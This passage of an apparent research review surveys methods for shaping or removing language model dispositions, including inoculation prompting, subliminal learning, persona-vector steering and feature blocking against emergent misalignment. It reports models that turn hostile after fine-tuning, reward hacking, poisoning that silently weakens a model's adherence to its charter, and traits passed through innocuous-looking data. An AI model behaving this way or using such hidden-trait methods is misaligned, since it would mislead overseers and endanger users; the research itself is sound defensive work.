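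The largest model, trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, followed it 90 per cent of the time when the policies later disagreed. The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 per cent) with cases that favoured the cheapest crew, and the model's adherence to the charter fell to 13 per cent. In conversation, the altered model still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so an interview would not have revealed that it was now much less disposed to follow it.

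This matches what the example with a single number *s* suggests. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still lacked some biology knowledge after fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, whereas here a few examples were enough to reverse a general policy. The comparison is loose because the model could already follow either policy, and the 164 examples directly demonstrated the new one.

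Baines and colleagues also tested rules that appeared in the midtraining documents but not in fine-tuning. The documents raised compliance with these rules from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model, and from 26 to 37 per cent in one with 27 billion weights. The gains were smaller when the documents described the rules without examples of an AI following them. Most conditions had a single training run, and companies may have better methods. Still, the results give little reason to expect a disposition to survive conflicting fine-tuning.

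Changing the data from the start of pretraining may help. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments into about 10 per cent of pretraining documents, including all those they classed as harmful. The comments applied a written set of principles to the preceding text. Models with 3 billion weights, trained on 500 billion tokens, made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas when the comments were included from the start. Neither filtering out the harmful documents nor adding the comments only at the end of pretraining gave this improvement.

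Tice and colleagues had found late training nearly as good as early training, possibly because their documents closely matched the test scenarios, while Minder's comments were not about the test dilemmas. In Minder's experiments, the advantage of starting early also grew with model size, from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in a larger one. For resisting attempts to obtain harmful answers, comments added at the end were enough. Like Tice's scenarios, the dilemmas offered two choices, so they have the same limits. The benefits also shrank when post-training used answers in a different style.

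Pretraining data may also matter more for a disposition that requires skill than for a simple one. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in pretraining, using an artificial world where researchers controlled all the data. This had little effect on how widely misbehaviour spread after fine-tuning on an easy task, but on a hard task, more misaligned examples made it spread further, relative to how strongly the model had learned it on the original task.

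### Inoculation prompting

Developers sometimes cannot remove every bad example from the fine-tuning data. This is serious because training on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can make a model misbehave in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tried alignment pretraining, but it did not prevent emergent misalignment.

In inoculation prompting, developers leave the bad answers in the training data but change every prompt to include an instruction to give them. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) gives the example "you write insecure code but otherwise are a helpful, harmless model". Writing insecure code then counts as following an instruction, so training is less likely to change how the model behaves in use, when developers leave the instruction out.

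A model with two weights, *b* and *c*, illustrates this. Its tendency to write insecure code is *b* + *c* when the instruction is present and *b* when it is absent. Before fine-tuning, *b* is 0 and *c* is 0.8, because the model already tends to follow instructions. Training on insecure code without the instruction raises *b* to 1. Training with the instruction only has to raise *b* + *c* by 0.2, so if both weights change equally, *b* ends at 0.1 and *c* at 0.9. The tendency without the instruction is then a tenth of what it would be after training without the instruction, but the tendency with the instruction is still 1.

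In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious very rarely misbehaved under ordinary prompts. Telling them "You are evil" easily brought the misbehaviour back, and prompts about writing code also did so to some degree, even one that asked for secure code.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) found a similar weakness when the training requests included a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as teaching a security course. After this training, GPT-4.1 appeared well behaved in standard tests but misbehaved when a test prompt also mentioned teaching. But GPT-4o, trained on the same data, gave misaligned answers only 0.3 per cent of the time with the teaching prompt.

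A developer could try to avoid accidental triggers by using an invented word. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) taught a model a new token for a quarantined setting during midtraining, then used it in the inoculation prompts. After fine-tuning on risky advice, every test prompt containing the token increased misbehaviour, including some in which the model was told it was not in quarantine. Some ordinary English synonyms for the token also increased misbehaviour. Before the fine-tuning, the same prompts had produced misaligned answers at most 2 per cent of the time.

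These triggers are partly predictable. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts bring back more of the suppressed behaviour when they produce activations closer to those from the inoculation prompt. Standard tests can miss the problem entirely, so testers could use this similarity to choose prompts.

Training on documents can have a similar effect without a special prompt. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment on reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. Training on documents that separated reward hacking from the idea of being a bad AI eliminated the emergent misalignment. Ordinary alignment training had made the model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned when it worked as an agent.

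### Subliminal learning

All these methods assume that developers can tell which text teaches which behaviour. In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a trait from a teacher model's output even though the text never mentions the trait. Alex Cloud and others first reported this in 2025. They told a teacher that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the numbers. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broad misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers.

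Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) showed in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that ordinary prose can carry a trait too. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects. A second model rejected paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed references to the animal. They then fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. It named dolphins 19.1 points more often than a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no such instruction, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The gains for elephants and wolves were only two or three points, and the gain for owls was not statistically significant.

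The effect persisted when the sentences contradicted the teacher's preference. After training on a dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases of insults to dolphins, the student named dolphins 18.1 points more often. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults had no significant effect, so frequent mentions of dolphins did not cause the increase. A filter based on meaning would flag nothing in the earlier case and would get the direction of the influence wrong in this one.

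The student may also acquire a different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals or cities, with 30 options in each category. For a teacher that prefers *z*, they measured how much more likely the student became to answer *z*′:

gain(*z*, *z*′) = average over questions of log(*P*after(*z*′) / *P*before(*z*′)).

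A teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than that of "emerald". Across five open models and several kinds of text, another option gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3 per cent of cases, compared with the roughly 97 per cent expected from random changes among 30 options. The teacher's own trait therefore came first far more often than chance, and related traits tended to gain along with it. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's exact trait could miss much of what it acquired.

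Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, which are small add-ons to the model, instead of changing all the weights. An adapter's rank limits how many independent directions it can change. In Qwen 2.5 7B, their main test model, a preference for cats transferred most strongly at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64. Transfer was weak or absent when the rank was too low or too high, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights.

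The effect also depended on the prompt. In the best case with Qwen's standard system prompt, fine-tuning raised the share of answers naming wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent. The same student named wolves 19.9 per cent of the time with a ChatGPT system prompt and 12.9 per cent with an empty prompt. Much of the effect came from the add-on's response to the word "Qwen". Switching the add-on off at that word removed most or all of the learned preference for the animals tested.

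The results on related traits do not contradict this account, because Zhao and Zhong used LoRA at rank 8 throughout. Gisler and colleagues fine-tuned their models through OpenAI's commercial service, which does not disclose its method, so it is unclear whether their results fit the account. Nief's evidence suggests that subliminal learning is less of a risk for developers who train all of a model's weights. However, LoRA is widely used, and a trait that appears only under the usual system prompt would still appear for most users.

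The known risk is greatest when teacher and student start from the same model, as they did in all three studies. A shared starting model is common when companies use a model to write training data for its next version. Since inspecting the text may reveal nothing, Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each dataset and testing that model directly for unwanted traits.

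## Changing a model's dispositions through its representations

When training text gives no sign of the disposition it teaches, developers can look for the disposition in the model's activations. Most experiments of this kind use emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and others first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, and the model then expressed a willingness to harm people when it answered unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) asked two versions of the open model DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. The version trained on secure code wrote "end the friendship", while the one trained on insecure code wrote about tracking the person down and threatening them with a gun.

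Emergent misalignment is a convenient test for methods that remove a disposition, because researchers can produce it on demand by fine-tuning a model and can compare the same model with and without it. The fine-tuning data also teaches a narrow task, such as writing insecure code or giving bad financial advice. A method fails the test if it prevents the misalignment only by stopping the model from learning that task.

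However, the effect does not always appear. After training on insecure code, Schreiber and Goldstein found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. After training on reckless medical advice, they found it in all 12. Small details of the data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but most of the apparent improvement came from a difference in answer length.

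### Blocking the features behind the misbehaviour

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, try to prevent emergent misalignment by restraining a few internal features while the model learns. Their main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. A sparse autoencoder splits the output of the model's 20th layer, out of 32, into about 131,000 features. They chose 20 of these in three steps:

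1. They ran the original model and a misaligned copy on 44 prompts and measured how much the average activation of each feature differed. They kept the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most.
2. They steered both models along each feature. Pushing a feature the way it had moved should make the original model misbehave (induction), and pushing it back should make the misaligned copy behave (repair). They kept about 80 features that did this best.
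3. For each of these, they found the strongest push that left no more than 10 per cent of the answers incoherent. They kept the 20 features with the largest effects at that strength.

The steering tests matter because many features change during fine-tuning without causing the misbehaviour. Restraining 20 random features did not reduce misalignment, and restraining the 20 that had changed most reduced it only partly.

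Ustaomeroglu and Qu then fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on the chosen features. Let *z*ₖ be the activation of feature *k* in the model during training, and *z*ₖ⁰ its activation in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. Training minimises

*L* = *L*task + λ × average over answer tokens of [Σ₊ ReLU(*z*ₖ − *z*ₖ⁰)² + Σ₋ ReLU(*z*ₖ⁰ − *z*ₖ)²],

where Σ₊ covers the features that rise with misalignment and Σ₋ those that fall. Suppose a feature in the rising group has an activation of 0.5 in the original model. If fine-tuning raises it to 0.8, the penalty is 0.3², or 0.09. If fine-tuning lowers it to 0.2, there is no penalty. The model can therefore go on using these features as much as it did before. That suits a disposition, because the model has to keep the underlying concept, which an eraser such as LEACE would try to remove.

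Without the penalty, 40 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers to a separate set of prompts were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. A penalty strength λ of 1,000 reduced this to 21 per cent with almost no loss of coherence. A strength of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of the answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers above the 20th worked better, reducing misalignment from 38 to 3 per cent while incoherence stayed near its starting level.

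The features found with financial advice also worked for six other kinds of bad training data, including health advice, legal advice and code with vulnerabilities. At a strength of 13,000, misalignment fell by 93 per cent on average. The share of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and the models' success at the narrow task fell by about 4 per cent. Different kinds of bad training data therefore seem to cause broad misbehaviour partly through the same features.

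Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared BLOCK-EM with inoculation prompting, a penalty on changes to the model's output, and two kinds of steering. One kind corrects the finished model's activations as it generates text, and the other, preventative steering, adds the unwanted trait to the activations during training. BLOCK-EM reduced misalignment more than any of these methods at similar levels of performance on the narrow task.

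### Why the misalignment came back

Those results come from a single pass through the training data. After two passes at a strength of 3,000, about 32 per cent of the answers were misaligned, not far below the 40 per cent seen after one pass without any penalty. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so the blocked features had not become active again. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested three explanations:

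- **The features had changed their meaning.** Fine-tuning might have altered the model so much that the old features no longer matched what it was doing. But the autoencoder still reconstructed the model's activations accurately, which is modest evidence against this.
- **Later layers had worked around the block.** Misalignment returned even when the team froze every layer after the 20th. In another test, they replaced the 20th layer's activations with the original model's for every word the misaligned model generated. This removed the misalignment completely, although the later layers were unchanged.
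- **The model had found other directions in the same layer.** A new search of the 20th layer found another 20 features that could induce and repair misalignment. Their average effect was about 60 per cent as large as that of the original set.

The evidence best fits the last explanation. A small calculation shows why the detour would take longer to appear. Suppose two features produce the misbehaviour *y* = *f*₁ + 0.1*f*₂, and the training data rewards *y* = 1. Both features start at zero, and training reduces ½(1 − *y*)². With no block, *y* reaches one half after about 0.7 units of training time, almost entirely through *f*₁. If a penalty holds *f*₁ at zero, *y* can still reach one half through *f*₂, but this takes about 69 units. A short training run would therefore produce almost no misbehaviour, even though the data still rewards it. Bender and colleagues suspected a similar redundancy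 in image models, where projecting out one direction left a shortcut in others.

The team then blocked 100 features, combining the original kind with features found in the model whose misalignment had returned. Misalignment was lower at every strength and stage of training they compared, but this restored only part of the protection. It is also unclear whether the newly found features caused the improvement, because larger sets generally suppressed misalignment more, and in other tests the source of the features made little difference between sets of the same size.

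### Persona vectors and preventative steering

BLOCK-EM needs a sparse autoencoder and a long search for features. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and others introduced in 2025, need only two sets of answers. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, describe the procedure. The model answers questions designed to bring out a trait, such as evil or sycophancy, once with instructions to show the trait and once with instructions to show its opposite. Another model discards the answers that do not comply. The persona vector at one layer is then

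*v* = mean activation in answers with the trait − mean activation in answers with its opposite.

This is the same difference between group means that Haghighatkhah and colleagues used to erase gender. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), such directions form early in pretraining and still steer the model after post-training. Post-training seems mainly to change how strongly the model expresses a trait it already represents.

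One could subtract *v* from the finished model's activations to suppress the trait. Preventative steering does the reverse and does it earlier: it adds *v* while the model learns from bad data, replacing each activation *h* with

*h* + ε*v*,

and leaves the vector out once training ends. Suppose that fitting the bad data requires the activations to move one unit along *v*. Without steering, the weights have to change enough to produce the whole unit. If steering supplies 0.8, the weights have to produce only 0.2. If steering supplies 1.5, training pushes the weights half a unit the other way.

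Grant and colleagues measured this reversal in Qwen 2.5 7B. Training on evil answers normally pushed the activations towards the evil direction, but training with steering pushed them away from it. The reversal cannot fully explain why steering protects the model, because steering still gave some protection when the team removed the part of the training signal that moved activations along this direction.

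They also compared steering with inoculation prompting. Training on very evil answers gave the model an evil score of 92 out of 100. Steering lowered the score to 33, and inoculation with three alternating prompts lowered it to 32. In a model that was already evil, steering lowered the score by 61 points compared with further training without a defence, while inoculation lowered it by less than one point. A single fixed prompt worked better than three but removed much less of an existing trait than steering did.

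Both methods can also prevent the model from learning harmless things. The team rewrote the evil answers in capital letters to see whether the model would learn to use them. Without a defence, 99 per cent of its text was in capitals, compared with 51 per cent with steering and 55 per cent with inoculation. Stronger settings nearly eliminated the evil behaviour, but they also stopped the model from learning to write in capitals.

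Steering can also alter traits that nobody meant to change. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) steered three models while training them on data that encouraged hallucination or sycophancy. Scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, varied by at most about two points as the strength of steering increased. Even at full strength, the models kept much of the trait, and expression of hallucination remained between 70 and 95 per cent. The effect on refusals was larger. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering against hallucination reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 61 to 22 per cent, perhaps by undoing damage from the training data, while steering against sycophancy raised it from 8 to 12 per cent. Each result comes from one run, so the small increase could be chance, but testing general ability is clearly not enough to judge whether steering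 is safe.

### Comparing steering with better data

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared steering with a change to the training data. They mixed in harmless conversations equal to 5 per cent of the original data, chosen with the score

*s* = (loss under misaligned models − loss under an aligned model) / loss under the aligned model.

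If a good answer has a loss of 1.0 under the aligned model and 1.5 under the misaligned ones, its score is 0.5. An answer with a high score is unlikely under a misaligned model, so training on it should discourage misalignment. The team left out refusals because including them made the model's other answers less coherent.

The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B as percentages. "Broad" is the share of misaligned answers to general questions, which should be low. "Narrow" is the share of bad answers on the subject of the training data, which should stay high if the model is to learn its task.

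| Defence | Legal advice, broad | Legal advice, narrow | Medical advice, broad | Medical advice, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 51.7 |
| Preventative steering | 1.0 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 29.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 16.5 | 18.1 | 9.8 | 52.5 |
| Selected harmless data | 0.8 | 21.7 | 1.5 | 52.4 |

Over four kinds of training data, steering reduced broad misalignment by an average of 96.6 per cent, and the selected data by 94.3 per cent. Steering also prevented much of the narrow learning, which may explain why it did worse than BLOCK-EM in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's comparison. That loss would hardly matter to a company whose data contains bad advice by accident, but in one test steering also prevented useful learning. Reinforcement learning alone raised a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems from 66 to 91 per cent. With an evil vector added during training, accuracy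 stayed at 66 per cent at low strength and fell to 38 per cent at the strength used in the other experiments. Mixing in randomly chosen harmless data did not hurt accuracy.

Developers can also use representations to choose training data. Chen and Arditi's team proposed running a model on each training dataset, projecting its activations onto persona vectors, and flagging datasets with high projections before training. A developer could then remove text whose effect on the model is not obvious to a reader.

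*Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) tested this on false but otherwise harmless answers. As the wrong answers in a mathematics dataset became more extreme, the share of misaligned responses after training rose from 4 to over 60 per cent. The data's projections onto dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism also rose, so the method looked promising.

It failed on a harder comparison between two datasets for each of 12 recent events, both about the same false outcome. The team generated one by instructing a model to assert the falsehood and the other by describing a coherent world in which it was true. The first kind of dataset caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 events, yet both kinds had similar projections on every trait. Ordinary content filters flagged at most 2.2 per cent of either kind. Misalignment was greatest when the model asserted the false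 outcome but its activations still marked the true one as more truthful. The extent to which the model still holds the true belief is known only after training, so a check on the original model can easily miss it.

### Erasing toxicity and restructuring the data

Concept ablation fine-tuning comes closer to erasure than steering and BLOCK-EM, which leave the trait's representation in place. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes the method as removing the directions that represent an unwanted concept from the activations throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn its task without them. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a roughly tenfold reduction in emergent misalignment in two models, but note that someone has to interpret each new model's features.

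Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, apply erasure to toxic writing. Their method, REPO, uses prompts that each have a toxic and a harmless continuation. A small classifier tries to tell from the representation of each token which kind of continuation it belongs to. The classifier learns to reduce its error, *L*class, while the language model minimises

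α*L*retain − (1 − α)*L*class.

*L*retain measures how far the model's predictions on harmless text have moved from the original ones, and α balances the two aims. Because of the minus sign, training pushes the model toward representations that the classifier gets wrong. The classifier's input is the last layer before the output, so if toxic and harmless text had identical representations there, the model would predict the same next words after both.

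To test relearning, the team fine-tuned the corrected models on ten toxic examples. The table shows toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, for a separate set of prompts before and after this fine-tuning.

| Method | GPT-2 Medium | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| REPO | 0.21 → 0.29 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| DPO | 0.22 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.30 |
| NPO | 0.23 → 0.38 | 0.44 → 0.46 |
| RMU | 0.36 → 0.46 | 0.36 → 0.58 |
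| Circuit breaking | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.41 → 0.40 |

REPO had the lowest toxicity after relearning in both models. On Gemma, however, its toxicity rose only slightly less than DPO's, and part of its advantage existed before the attack. Fine-tuning Gemma on 1,000 harmless examples left REPO's toxicity almost unchanged but raised DPO's from 0.24 to 0.30, the same increase that the ten toxic examples had caused. The attack was very weak, with only ten examples, and both models are small. Confusing one classifier also does not prove that the information is gone. Kumar and colleagues found that adversarial training of this kind can leave a model relying on the concept.

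Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, change the training data first to make the representations easier to edit. Harmful and harmless requests are often hard to separate with a linear boundary, especially when a user disguises a harmful request with a jailbreak. Their method, COCA, rewrites the training answers so that the model reasons about the request, names any harmful concept in it, such as "evading law enforcement", and then refuses or answers. Learning to name the concept should make it easier to read linearly from the model's representations, and so easier to remove with a linear edit. Plots of the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B showed a clearer separation after this training.

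The team combined the rewritten data with LoFiT, which learns vectors to add to the outputs of selected attention heads. The average success rate across six kinds of jailbreak fell from 44.9 per cent with ordinary data to 10.4 per cent with the rewritten data. With ReFT, which learns a linear change to the representations, it fell from 44.3 to 22.4 per cent. With LoFiT, the rewritten data slightly raised scores on three mathematics tests and one of two coding tests, but lowered the other coding score from 47.8 to 45.7 per cent. Replacing the specific harm in each answer with one generic phrase made every kind of jailbreak more successful.

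Some of this improvement probably comes from teaching the model to think before it answers, regardless of any change to its representations. LoFiT with different reasoning data reached 17.1 per cent. Circuit breaking gained almost nothing from the rewritten data, going from 7.8 to 7.0 per cent. LoFiT and ReFT also learn their edits from examples of good answers, so these results do not show that a calculated eraser such as LEACE would work better on the restructured model.

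### Stopping the training early

A developer may be able to avoid emergent misalignment by stopping fine-tuning early, without changing the data or editing the representations. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout fine-tuning on insecure code and found that most became misaligned well after they had learned the task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the task by step 8 of 40 and still behaved about as well as a version trained on secure code.

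Emergent misalignment appeared in seven combinations of open model and random seed. In five of them, stopping training early avoided it and kept at least 90 per cent of the task performance. The other two kept 75 and 87 per cent. OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not give the researchers access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they trained the model at 3 per cent of the default learning rate instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 per cent of the task performance.

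Early stopping worked much less well for reckless medical advice. Misalignment appeared after the models had learned about 39 per cent of the task on average, and no model reached 90 per cent without becoming misaligned. Advice that endangers patients is already close to the harmful behaviour in the test, so a model is less likely to learn one without the other.

A stopping point counted as safe if the model showed no statistically significant difference from one trained on secure code, but this test could miss a small change in disposition. Adversarial prompts revealed such a change in Qwen3-235B, whose early-stopped version behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned one. The early-stopped version of DeepSeek-V3.1 withstood the prompts about as well as the version trained on secure code.
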